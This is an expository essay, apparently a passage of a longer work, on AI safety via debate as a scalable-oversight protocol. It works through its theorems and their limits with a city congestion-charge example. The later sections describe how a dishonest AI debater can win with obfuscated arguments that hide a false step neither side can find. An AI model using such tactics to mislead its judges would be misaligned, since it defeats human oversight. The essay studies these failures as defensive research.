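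Another worry is that debate will push simulated judges towards questions unlike any in their training. Buhl, posting on the forum as Marie_DB, replied that the safety case sketch deals with this by keeping later questions similar to those used in training and by continuing to train the system while it is in use. This is harder when the question is about a policy that no city has tried.

### When the truth is expensive to obtain

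Dai also asked how anyone could find the right value of ε when many of the questions have no known true answers to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that for some questions, a larger team with more expertise and time can produce a more accurate answer, which researchers can use to check ordinary judgements. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds the most protection the system can have while remaining useful, which may be less than it needs.

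The larger team is a better check when finding the truth is possible but takes a lot of work. If raters decide in ten minutes whether a study has a flaw, three statisticians with a week will probably catch most of the raters' mistakes, but not those that statisticians also make. The comparison measures how far quick judgement falls short of careful judgement, which may itself be wrong.

Forum discussions of debate have also separated questions whose true answers take a lot of work to find from questions that may have no true answer until people have deliberated. Some philosophers would put ethical questions in the second group. If they are right, M can hardly be mistaken about ethics, because long and careful reflection determines the answer. But whether a congestion charge reduces serious injuries doesn't depend on what a panel concludes, however long it reflects.

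Debate's defenders can fairly reply that no other overseer does better. A councillor who ignores the AI systems and reads the research alone relies on the same fallible human judgement, with less time and without an opponent to point out mistakes. The goal in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is to give AI systems the same incentives that unlimited human judgement would give them, and it is hard to think of a higher standard that people could apply. If the council could learn from an afternoon's debate what an expert panel would conclude after ten years of study, it would be foolish to turn the debate down because the panel might be wrong.

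But a real panel that worked for ten years would also test its ideas and revise them in light of the results. Bowkis and colleagues credit this process with much of the progress of science, and note that it works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. Judges who only weigh arguments would have to do without it, although developers might restore some of it by scoring debates against later results. The panel of 1880 could have asked somebody to run Michelson and Morley's experiment before reaching a verdict, but the city's nearest equivalent would be to introduce the charge.

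## A world that cannot be simulated: too long to compute or not known

People who say that nobody can simulate a city may mean that the simulation would take too long to run, that nobody can measure the city's present state well enough to start one, or that nobody knows the rule for how the city changes from one moment to the next. Debate helps when a simulation is too long for the judge to run. It cannot make up for a missing measurement or rule, as a short proof from the definitions of completeness and soundness shows.

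### A simulator that takes too long to run

Suppose the city owns a traffic simulator. It starts from a list of every vehicle's position, speed and destination, and at each step a fixed rule moves them all forward by one second. Alice claims that the simulator will have recorded nine serious injuries after a million steps, or about eleven and a half days of traffic under the charge, and Bob says she is wrong.

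They can settle this by repeatedly halving the disputed steps. Alice states where every vehicle is after step 500,000, and Bob picks the half he rejects. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single second, and the judge applies the rule to it. Two years of traffic would take about 63 million steps and 26 rounds. If the simulator uses random numbers to decide whether a driver brakes in time, both sides can agree on those numbers beforehand.

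Debate saves the judge from running the simulator, but in the 2023 protocols each debater still has to run it once. If a run would take a thousand years on the fastest computer available, neither debater could finish it. Only theorems that assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, such as the one from 2018, cover that case.

If Alice wins, the judge has learned what the simulator would output. The last check was whether one list of vehicles follows from another under the simulator's rule, not whether real cars would have moved that way. If the programmers assumed that drivers never change their route to avoid the charge, Bob can't win by pointing out that real drivers do. If the simulator made different assumptions, the same two debaters could argue just as well and the judge could reach the opposite verdict.

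A council that pays consultants to run a traffic model could still use debate to check that the figures in their report came from the model. Checking whether the model resembles the city is a separate task that requires information about the city.

### Weather: a known rule and an uncertain start

Weather forecasters know the rules that govern the weather much better than traffic planners know the rules that govern traffic. Physicists worked out the laws of moving air long ago, and forecasting centres run programs that apply them. But forecasters never know the exact starting state of the atmosphere, and small errors in their estimate of it grow as the forecast extends further ahead.

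In 1966, Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error one eighth the size of the difference between two unrelated days' weather would ruin a forecast in 15 days, and halving that error would add only five days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the common estimate of a two-week limit to this result. Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a firm limit, known as the butterfly effect in its strict sense. If smaller errors grow faster, each improvement in measurement adds less forecast time than the one before.

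Recent estimates are not much longer. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 finding that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AIFS-SUBS* that information about the atmosphere's starting state is lost after roughly two to three weeks. Their AI model, built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, makes forecasts up to six weeks ahead. At that range they score weekly averages, because daily weather varies too much. The remaining skill comes from things that change slowly, such as sea temperature.

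The limit on weather forecasting may be further away. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to work backwards from the weather that followed to the starting state that would have produced the best forecast. Their changes to the starting states were about as small as ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere, but they reduced the average forecast error ten days ahead by 86%. In a smaller set of 61 cases, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and had detectable skill for 33.

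This method can find the starting states only after the weather being forecast has been observed, and Vonich and Hakim know of no way to find them in real time. Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When they put the same starting states into a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

AI weather models may also mislead us about how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models lack the butterfly effect because they learn from records that leave out small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and tiny errors in its starting state grew slowly. In the version with one-hour steps, such errors grew much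 faster and forecasts were useful for only two days.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether it will rain on the city's marathon, three months away. They have the same perfect physics program and plenty of time to run it. Alice starts it from one state of the atmosphere and gets rain, while Bob starts it from a slightly different state and gets sunshine. Both states fit every weather station's readings. Halving would find no mistake in either run, because Alice and Bob both ran the program correctly.

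Some forecasts are possible even when the starting conditions are uncertain. We can predict that July will be warmer than January without knowing which days in July will be wet. The city's question is also about a total, the number of serious injuries over two years, and totals are often easier to predict than individual events. But to predict how a charge would change the total, Alice and Bob need to know how drivers respond to charges.

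### Two worlds with the same evidence

There is no law of physics for how drivers respond to a new charge. If the records contain enough evidence to work out the response, debate can bring that evidence to the judge, but sometimes the records don't contain enough.

Two worlds are possible. In the bus world, drivers who give up their cars will take the bus, and serious injuries will fall. In the moped world, many of them will buy mopeds, and serious injuries will rise. Nobody has paid the charge yet, and the drivers don't know what they will do. Every record, survey, sensor reading and expert opinion available before the verdict is the same in both worlds.

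Alice claims that the charge will reduce serious injuries. A debate protocol has completeness c if, when the claim is true and Alice is honest, she persuades the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. It has soundness s if, when the claim is false and Bob is honest, Alice persuades the judge with probability at most s, whatever she does. The definition in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires c to be above ½ and s below ½.

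Suppose the Alice who would be honest in the bus world debates the Bob who would be honest in the moped world, and the judge accepts Alice's claim with probability p.

1. In the bus world the claim is true and Alice is honest. Completeness holds against every opponent, including this Bob, so p is at least c.
2. In the moped world the claim is false and Bob is honest. Soundness holds against every opponent, including this Alice, so p is at most s.
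3. The debaters behave the same way in both worlds, and the judge gets the same answer to every query. So p is the same in both worlds.

Together these give

c ≤ p ≤ s

which is impossible, because c is greater than s. No protocol can be both complete and sound for this question. Faster computers, longer debates and wiser judges would make no difference, because the proof doesn't depend on any of them.

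Even if Alice could foresee what drivers will do, the judge could not tell whether she or Bob had real foresight unless she could point to something the judge can check. In the bus world, a dishonest Bob could claim to foresee a rush for mopeds and say exactly what an honest Bob with real foresight would say in the moped world. Debate can only spread information that the parties already have.

This is consistent with the earlier theorems, which guarantee only that debate matches the full procedure M. If the oracle gives the same answers in both worlds, M gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them.

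A similar condition applies to the judge who reads only about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to read all of them, although it reads only a few in any one debate. If the judge couldn't read one bit, changing that bit could change the right answer without changing anything the judge sees. In the paper's model both debaters can see the whole question, so their knowledge of the missing bit doesn't make up for the judge's lack of access.

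### When the evidence differs slightly

The proof extends to worlds whose evidence differs a little, so it addresses the fair objection that no two worlds would match this closely. In the moped world, for example, dealers might already be getting more enquiries, and a good debater would notice.

Let δ be the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of anything the judge might observe. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. The probability that the judge accepts Alice's claim can then differ between the worlds by at most δ, so a protocol can be complete and sound only if

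c − s ≤ δ

The 2023 theorem for oracles whose answers vary by chance has c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, so the evidence in the two worlds must differ by at least 1/5. If the probabilities of each answer differ by at most ε, m queries can produce a total difference of at most mε, so the judge needs at least (c − s)/ε queries.

Suppose 10.0% of drivers in the bus world and 10.1% in the moped world would tell a survey that they are thinking of buying a moped. Here ε is 0.001, so the judge needs at least 200 answers, but a standard calculation for comparing two percentages puts the actual number near 23,000.

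*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses the same idea in a proof about two competing AI systems that advise a judge on which of two predictive models is more accurate. In the proof, the two models agree on every input except one, which comes up with probability η. The dishonest system argues exactly as an honest one would if the other model were correct. A judge who sees only random examples can't expose it until that input turns up, which takes on the order of 1/η examples, or on the order of a thousand if the input comes up once in a thousand times.

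A judge who can choose what to test does far better. Canetti and colleagues designed a protocol that finds a model almost as accurate as the better of the two, and the judge needs to check the truth only once. Their example is AI models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may mean making the proteins, purifying them and photographing them with an electron microscope, so the number of experiments the judge needs matters a great deal.

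The council has no such choice, because the decisive test would be what happens on its own streets during two years of charging, and nobody can know that until the two years have passed.

Alice could make a more modest claim, such as "On the evidence available today, the charge will probably reduce serious injuries." This claim is about the evidence, so it is either true in both worlds or false in both, and the proof no longer rules out a guarantee. The council would learn what the evidence supports, but in one of the two worlds the evidence would still mislead it.

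### Reasoning that people can follow and facts that nobody has

A different worry is that an AI system will reason in ways that no person can follow. Brown-Cohen and Irving replied that people could in principle reproduce the reasoning in steps they can judge. Their reply relies on the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps.

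But an AI system still computes its forecast from its inputs. Those inputs are the same in the bus world and the moped world, so the forecast is the same, and it is wrong in one of those worlds. Suppose people break a thousand-step forecast into a billion small steps and approve every one. They have confirmed that the forecast follows from the inputs, but they would have approved the same steps in the other world, so their approval does not show whether the forecast is correct.

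If every physical process is a computation, then the thesis applies to the city itself, and some program would simulate the city correctly. But that program's existence doesn't give anyone its code or the data it would need to start.

The reply is stronger against people who are too quick to say the information doesn't exist. Researchers once estimated that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. As Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out, AI models trained on about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based forecasts on many measures. The old estimate assumed forecasters would look for a past day closely resembling today, but modern methods get much more out of the same records.

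Similarly, an AI system might find evidence in old crash reports of how drivers will respond to a charge, even if every human analyst had missed it. If people could check the system's reasoning, debate could bring the discovery to the judge. The two-worlds proof applies only when the records contain no such evidence, which is hard to be sure of in advance.

### What a judge can learn from samples

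Often a judge can't get answers to exact questions about the world but can collect random examples from it, such as crash reports. Theorists treat these examples as samples from a probability distribution that the judge doesn't know. An AI system called the prover knows the whole distribution and tries to convince the judge of some fact about it, but the judge doesn't trust the prover.

*Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) describes Herman and Rothblum's 2022 results on three properties of a distribution over N possible values: how many of the values ever occur, how unpredictable they are, and how far they are from being equally likely. A judge working alone needs close to N samples to estimate any of these, but with an untrusted prover's help needs only about √N. If the city divides its crash reports among a million combinations of street and hour, that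 is on the order of a thousand reports instead of a million.

For some claims the judge can't manage with fewer than about √N samples. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) discusses a prover who claims that all the values are equally likely. Suppose a judge has 100 crash reports and there are a million combinations of street and hour. If crashes are spread evenly over all of them, the chance of seeing the same combination twice is about 0.5%. If crashes happen in only half of them, it is about 1%. The judge will almost certainly see 100 different combinations in both cases, so the reports do little to tell them apart. The prover can't make up for the missing samples, because the judge could work out alone what an honest prover would say about an even spread. Adding more provers who make the same claim doesn't help either.

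The opposite claim, that a distribution is far from even, takes far fewer samples to check. Canonne and colleagues proved that a prover can show this with a fixed number of samples, however many possible values there are. If crashes happen in only half of the combinations, the prover can say which half, and the judge can draw ten more reports. If the crashes were spread evenly over all the combinations, the chance of all ten falling in the named half would be less than one in a thousand.

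A second debater makes a large difference here. If Alice claims that crashes are evenly spread, the judge doesn't have to collect a thousand reports. If she is wrong, Bob can name the half where they happen and win with ten reports, but no half he names will pass the test if she is right.

Judges can also use samples to check a predictive model. An untrusted system, the prover, has learned to make predictions from data, and the judge wants to check the result without repeating the work. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff with formalizing this problem in 2021. According to Canetti and colleagues, measuring a model's error to within 1% by their method takes about 10,000 examples for which the prover looks up the true answers. To catch a lying prover, the judge then needs about 100 examples with known answers that the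 prover hasn't seen. With two competing provers, the judge can pick one example on which they disagree, look up the true answer, and trust the prover that got it right.

All these methods need samples from the distribution the question is about. Weather forecasters get a new sample every day, so a judge can test the claim that a model gives useful forecasts nine days ahead by comparing a few months of forecasts with the weather that followed. The city has thousands of crash reports from its own streets, but all of them come from times without a charge. London and New York have reports from streets with a charge, but whether those reports apply to this city depends on why injuries changed in those cities.

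The city could collect its own samples by charging drivers in one district for six months. If many of them bought mopeds, the council would have evidence that it is in the moped world before it decided on the full scheme. But drivers who expect the charge to end might put up with the bus for six months and buy a moped only if the charge became permanent.

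## Chance: noisy answers, known odds and events that happen once

Chance would complicate the city's question even if the charge were permanent and everybody knew how drivers would respond to it. Suppose the charge lowers the expected number of serious injuries over two years (the average over many imagined repeats) from 100 to 95. If injuries happen independently, the city still has about a 37% chance of counting at least as many as in the previous two years. Bob could then cite the count against Alice, even though she would be right about the expected number.

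Alice and Bob can avoid that confusion by agreeing to debate the expected number. Whether the theorems then help depends on what anyone can know about the odds. The odds of a dice game follow from its rules. Nobody knows in advance what share of people will call a study flawed, but a judge can estimate the share by asking more people. An election happens once, so nobody can measure how often each side would win.

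### Odds that everyone knows

In *Games against nature* (1985), Christos Papadimitriou studied games in which a skilled player takes turns with coin tosses instead of an opponent. The question is whether the player can win with a probability of at least one half. Feigenbaum (1998) explains in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* that these games cover exactly the problems in PSPACE, just as games between two skilled players do.

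A computer can work out the odds by visiting the branches of the game one at a time, keeping a running total for each level and reusing the rest of its memory. The 2018 theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, including this one, so a debate can settle the answer. Playing the game might not settle it, because the chance of winning could differ from one half by less than one in a billion.

Many planning problems have this form. In one of Papadimitriou's, a process moves at random between states, and each decision costs money and changes the odds of the next move. The question is whether some strategy reaches the goal at an expected cost within the budget. In another, a traveller crosses a network whose links may fail, with odds that depend on where the traveller is. Each question includes every probability, so a short description fixes the whole random process, even if it has far too many possible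 histories to list.

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, proved that some of these problems are as hard to approximate closely as to solve exactly. One is a solitaire version of mah-jongg in which the hidden tiles lie in random order. Estimating the best player's chance of winning, even to within a factor that grows with the number of tiles, is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The difficulty comes from having to find the best decisions. If the player followed a simple fixed plan, anyone could estimate the chance of winning by playing a few thousand random games and counting the wins.

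Condon and colleagues also proved that a judge can settle any PSPACE question by reading a constant number of bits from a debate in which one debater only tosses coins. That result fails with most oracles, because such a debate is a kind of interactive proof, and these proofs lose some of their power when the judge has to consult people.

### A council that can change its mind

Alice and Bob can debate an expected value, as in this small example. Suppose everyone agrees that the city can expect 100 serious injuries over two years without a charge. With a charge, there is a 70% chance that drivers will take the bus and a 30% chance that they will buy mopeds. Once the council sees which has happened, it can leave the charge alone or extend it to mopeds. The results below are invented.

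| What drivers do | What the council does next | Possible injuries | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus (70%) | Leaves the charge alone | 80 or 100, equally likely | 90 |
| Take the bus (70%) | Extends it to mopeds | 90 or 100, equally likely | 95 |
| Buy mopeds (30%) | Leaves the charge alone | 120 or 140, equally likely | 130 |
| Buy mopeds (30%) | Extends it to mopeds | 100 (75%) or 120 (25%) | 105 |

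The council should leave the charge alone if drivers take the bus and extend it if they buy mopeds. The expected number of injuries is then

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 105 = 94.5

If the council never extended the charge, the expected number would be 102, which is worse than having no charge at all.

Now suppose Alice falsely claims that the council can get the expected number down to 90. She has to state a figure for each thing drivers might do, and the judge checks that the weighted average is 90. She says 90 if they take the bus, which is true, and 90 if they buy mopeds, which is false. Bob picks the mopeds. Alice must then name the council's decision, and she chooses to extend the charge. The judge calculates 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 120 = 105 and rules against her.

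Like halving a computation, this works because a false total always has a false figure beneath it. Thirty chance events in a row, each with two outcomes, would produce more than a billion possible histories, but the judge would check only about 30 averages. As before, Bob would have to know which branch was wrong.

As with the traffic simulator, the verdict depends on assumptions that the debate doesn't test, here the odds in the table. If the odds were 70% for mopeds and 30% for buses, the expected number would be 100.5 even with the best decisions, and the charge would do slight harm.

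A robotics text, *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, contrasts a robot that has "no idea what nature will do" with one that has watched nature and gathered statistics. A council without statistics could let Bob choose how drivers respond, which turns the question into an ordinary game between two skilled players. Alice would then have to show that injuries fall whatever drivers do. She would fail with the figures above, because the council can expect 105 at best if drivers buy mopeds. Few policies would pass this test, since almost any policy can go wrong in some imaginable way.

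### Answers that vary from one person to the next

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so the second theorem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows the oracle's answers to vary. Each question has a fixed probability of receiving a yes, and the oracle answers independently each time, as if the judge were asking a random person.

The computation M that the debaters argue about now has a random result too. If the claim is true, M outputs 1 at least two thirds of the time, and if it is false, at most one third of the time. The debate goes through M's steps in order:

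1. Alice states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is 1, given the earlier entries it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number between 0 and 1, using separate copies so that neither side can see the other's number first. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
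4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it.
5. If Bob stops it, the judge puts that step's question to the oracle many times and compares the share of yeses with Alice's probability, as in the caffeine review.
6. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice wins if the last entry is 1.

Suppose Alice's probability is 0.75 and the two random numbers are 0.40 and 0.85. They add up to 1.25, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.25, so the entry is 1. If Alice drew the number alone, she could announce whichever one suited her and nobody could prove she had cheated. The combined number is random as long as one side's number is random and the other side can't see it in advance.

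Alice can still cheat a little. She could shift each probability by a tenth of a percentage point in whichever direction helps her, and the judge would need an enormous number of answers to notice. Over a long computation, many small shifts might change the result. The theorem therefore applies only to computations that small shifts can't change much. M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

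|P[M with O outputs 1] − P[M with O′ outputs 1]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question)

If M asks one person one question and repeats the answer, K is about 1, because changing the oracle's probability of a yes by one percentage point changes M's by one percentage point. K is much larger if M asks 100 people and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. If everybody is certain to say no, the number is never odd. If each person has a 1% chance of saying yes, it is odd 43% of the time. A change of one percentage point in each person's probability therefore moves the result by 43 points, so K is at least 43.

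A majority vote protects a computation against a few wrong answers, but it can also raise K. When opinion is evenly divided, a small shift can change which side wins. For a vote of 101 people, K is about 8.

For a K-Lipschitz computation M of T steps, the theorem guarantees that an honest Alice wins a true claim with probability at least 3/5, and that a dishonest Alice wins a false one with probability at most 2/5. These thresholds are modest because M itself can be wrong a third of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises the honest side's chance of winning. The judge makes on the order of K² queries per debate, and each debater does on the order of K²T log T work. K is at most about T for any computation, but the judge saves effort only if K is well below √T. Above √T, K² exceeds T and running M directly would be easier.

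### Twenty million answers to one question

The number of queries doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it is large. The published protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge ask the disputed question 192 × d² × ln 100 times. For K = 1, d is 150 and the number of answers is

192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

The judge needs so many answers because the share of yeses must be within 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points, of Alice's probability. At one minute per answer, a single dispute would take about 166 years of full-time work. For the majority vote with a K of 8, the number of answers rises to about 1.3 billion.

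One query was enough when the oracle always gave the same answer, but no human panel could answer the same question 20 million times. The number of queries is constant, as the theorem guarantees, but still far too large to be practical.

The constants are not tuned, though, and seem to have been chosen to keep the proof simple. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, gives the same guarantee with about 3.3 million answers. The protocol is also stricter than necessary. If d were 15K, the same proof would still give an honest Alice at least a 57% chance of winning a true claim and a dishonest Alice at most a 46% chance of winning a false one. With both changes, the judge would need about 33,000 answers, although it would have to repeat the debate more often to reach the same confidence.

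The number can be smaller still when few people are qualified to answer. If the oracle represents 500 specialists with settled opinions, the judge can ask each of them once and learn exactly what share holds each opinion. The large numbers apply when the oracle represents a huge population, or when the same person might answer differently if asked again.

Irving also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In the forum thread announcing it, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The Lean version builds the random draw into the rules instead of combining two numbers. It also has different constants, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust those. The Lean statement lists soundness as 3/5 because it counts the honest side's wins. When another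 mathematician asked about the figures, Irving replied that they only need to be above one half.

The two versions also define K differently. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof needs the Lipschitz condition only for the question under debate, while the paper requires it for every possible question at once. This makes the Lean theorem slightly stronger, since a computation may be stable for one question but not another. The computer has checked that the guarantee follows from the condition, but someone still has to show that a real computation meets the condition.

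### An outbreak near its tipping point

The 2023 paper defends the Lipschitz condition by arguing that if tiny errors can change an answer, asking for that answer is hardly meaningful. This is reasonable for a poll, since nobody needs to know whether an odd number of people dislike a study. But tiny differences can also change what happens in the world, and people may badly need to know the result.

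Suppose the city has 100 cases of a new infection and wants to reopen its theatres. Let R be the average number of people each case infects. Reopening the theatres would raise R from 0.99 to 1.05. Alice claims the outbreak would still die out, and Bob says it would keep spreading.

Epidemiologists often model the early part of an outbreak as a branching process, in which each infected person infects a random number of others. York University's *Branching Processes for Early Outbreak Dynamics* gives the rule that the outbreak always dies out if R, the average number of people each case infects, is 1 or less, but might not if R is above 1.

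Let q be the probability that the chain of infections from one case dies out. For that to happen, the chains from everybody that person infects must die out too. If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, this gives

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 1.05, q is about 0.906, so the chain from a single case usually dies out. But the outbreak ends only if all 100 chains die out, and the probability of that is 0.906¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. Increasing R from 0.99 to 1.05 therefore raises the probability of lasting spread from zero to about 99.995%.

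The result also depends on how evenly the infections are divided among cases. In many outbreaks, most people infect nobody and a few infect dozens. Toth, in *R/pExtinct.R*, a short program for calculating outbreak risks, allows for this with a second number, k, which is smaller when a few people cause most of the infections:

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

| R | Chance of lasting spread if infections are Poisson | Chance if a few people cause most infections (k = 0.1) |
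|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.01 | 86% | 17% |
| 1.02 | 98% | 30% |
| 1.05 | 99.995% | 59% |

Suppose each infected person meets 100 others, and M queries the oracle on whether the infection passes on at each meeting. The probability of a yes is 0.0099 with the theatres closed and 0.0105 with them open. This difference of 0.0006 changes the result from 0 to almost 1, so K must be more than 1,600. Under the published protocol, the judge would need more than 50 trillion answers to settle one disputed meeting.

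If Alice and Bob used the settings for K = 1 anyway, Alice could win with a false claim by stating 0.0099 for every meeting when the truth was 0.0105. An honest Bob stops the debate only if his own estimate differs from hers by at least 1/300 (about 0.0033), so he would almost never stop it. If he did, the judge would side with Alice, because her error of 0.0006 is well within the permitted 1/600 (about 0.0017). The transcript would show the outbreak dying out when it would almost certainly continue.

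The jump from 0% to 99.995% describes the very long run, and a real outbreak would eventually run short of people to infect. But a council would notice the difference much sooner. If each round of infection takes five days, then after a year, or 73 rounds, the average number of new cases per round would fall from 100 to 48 with an R of 0.99, or rise to about 3,500 with an R of 1.05. Early estimates of R often have a margin of error larger than the gap between 0.99 and 1.05.

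A less demanding question would make K smaller. If the evidence suggests that R is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the chance of lasting spread is just under one half. Raising both ends of that range by 0.01 increases the chance by only about five percentage points, whereas raising a known R from 1.00 to 1.01 increases it from 0% to 86%. The council would learn how worried to be on the present evidence, but not whether this outbreak will spread.

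### An election that happens once

The outbreak consists of many similar meetings, so researchers can study some to estimate the odds for the rest. But some of the events that matter most to the city happen only once. Suppose the charge will last two years only if the council elected next May keeps it. Alice writes down a 70% chance that it will. Bob thinks 30% is closer and stops the debate.

The protocol now requires the judge to sample the oracle, but next May's election will happen only once, so the judge can't sample it 20 million times. Under the theorem, Alice is honest if she states the oracle's true probability to within a small error. No experiment could show what that probability is for the election, and it isn't obvious that there is one. In *A Note on Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Shubik calls it a "heroic assumption" that probability theory is valid and useful in such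 situations.

Waiting for the election gives the judge a single draw. If the new council keeps the charge, that favours Alice's 70% over Bob's 30%, but it would not be very surprising under either. A judge who sided with Alice whenever the charge survived would be right 70% of the time. If Bob had said 65%, the same rule would be right only 52.5% of the time on average, which is little better than tossing a coin. (Scoring each debater on many different forecasts can reveal more, but it tests their general record and leaves this one probability unsettled.)

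The judge could survey people instead. The question "Would a randomly chosen political scientist say that the next council will keep the charge?" has a definite probability of a yes, and the judge can sample answers to it. The theorem then applies to opinions about the election rather than its outcome. Those opinions may be well informed, and a council with no better guide may find them useful.

A survey can also distort the opinions it collects, because the oracle in the theorem answers only yes or no. If every political scientist thinks the charge has a 60% chance of surviving, they may all answer yes, and the judge will record 100%. The judge can get closer to what they believe by asking each for a probability and averaging, or by asking whether the chance is above 50%, then above 60%, and so on.

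A larger survey may add no information about the election, because the respondents may all have read the same two polls. A similar problem affects a later protocol that splits claims into subclaims and relies on independent evidence to keep them stable. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* quotes its designers as admitting that this independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles".

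Another substitute is a reference class, a group of past events that resemble the one in question. Suppose 12 cities have introduced a charge and then held an election, and nine of the new councils kept it. Alice cites that 75%. Bob replies with a figure of 25%, because in four of those cities the charge had been running for less than a year by the election, as it will have been here, and only one of the four kept it.

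Both figures correctly report how often charges survived, but in different groups of cities, and the judge can check them in an afternoon. Neither measures this city's chances until someone decides which group it belongs in. Bob's cities are more like this one, but there are only four of them. If each group were a random sample of similar cities, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 81% for Bob's four and from 43% to 95% for Alice's 12. The protocol's test requires the share to within a fraction of a percentage point, and no group of cities will ever be large enough to provide that precision.

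Arguing about reference classes is still useful. Alice would struggle to defend a 99% chance of survival when three of the 12 councils scrapped their charges, and without Bob the judge might never have heard about the four recent ones. But the choice between the two groups depends on how much it matters that voters have had time to get used to a charge. A debate can establish which group most people would find more relevant if the judge asked them, but this is again a survey of opinion, this time about which cities are alike.

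Most forecasts combine events that repeat with events that don't. Suppose we estimate from crash records that a charge kept for the full two years would prevent ten serious injuries, and that one scrapped after the election would prevent none. If the chance that the charge is kept is 70%, as Alice says, the expected number of injuries prevented is seven. With Bob's 30%, it is three. Another thousand crash reports could improve the estimate of ten, but wouldn't help the judge choose between Alice's probability and Bob's.

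## Probabilities for subclaims: prover-estimator debate and stability

In the debates so far, Bob has won by pointing to the step that Alice got wrong. But he may know that her conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate for this case in 2025. Bob gives each of Alice's subclaims a probability instead of having to choose a step to attack, and she has to say which of his probabilities are wrong.

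Using probabilities for subclaims seems well suited to questions about consequences, because a probability is often the most anyone can honestly offer. But the guarantee that an honest Alice can win applies only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her conclusion still holds despite small errors in the answers.

### Errors that neither side can find

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano imagine a dishonest debater who claims that RSA-2048 is prime.

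Suppose Alice makes that claim. She picks a number X and splits her claim into two parts, that no factor is smaller than X and that no factor is larger. Bob has run a test that proves her wrong, so he knows that at least one part is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number, which he can't do, so he guesses. Alice splits the part he chose in the same way, and after many rounds the judge almost certainly ends up checking a number that isn't a factor. Alice wins with an obfuscated argument, which is one that both sides know contains an error that neither can find.

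Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular argument would fool anyone. Bob could explain that the proof behind his test is far easier to check than the factoring problem, so if Alice can't find a mistake in it, there probably isn't one. They were more worried by debates they ran between people about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater on any of these problems could build a false argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one.

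They also give a general recipe for defending a false answer F. Alice picks a statement S that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: S is true, and if S is true then so is F. Exactly one of these is false. If S is true, the second claim is false because F is false, and if S is false, the first claim is false. She can split each claim again with a new statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims and only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

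Honest arguments can look much the same. The debaters had written out less than half of one honest physics argument, and it already had about 30 parts. In the branches they finished, their largest disagreement was over whether a claim was nearly certain or 96% likely. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the answer before siding with the honest debater.

The same problem could arise with the city's injury records. Suppose the city has ten districts, each with ten neighbourhoods of ten streets, and Alice claims that the police records for all 1,000 streets are complete. Bob knows they aren't, because the hospitals treated one more serious injury than the police recorded, but neither he nor Alice knows which street the missing injury happened on. If Bob has to choose a district, then a neighbourhood, then a street for the judge to investigate, he has a one in a thousand chance of choosing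 the right street.

### Alice splits the claim and Bob estimates

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version of the protocol. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debate has d levels, with q subclaims at each. Everyone agrees beforehand on a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if all its parts are". The organisers also choose a number ρ that limits how delicate an argument may be.

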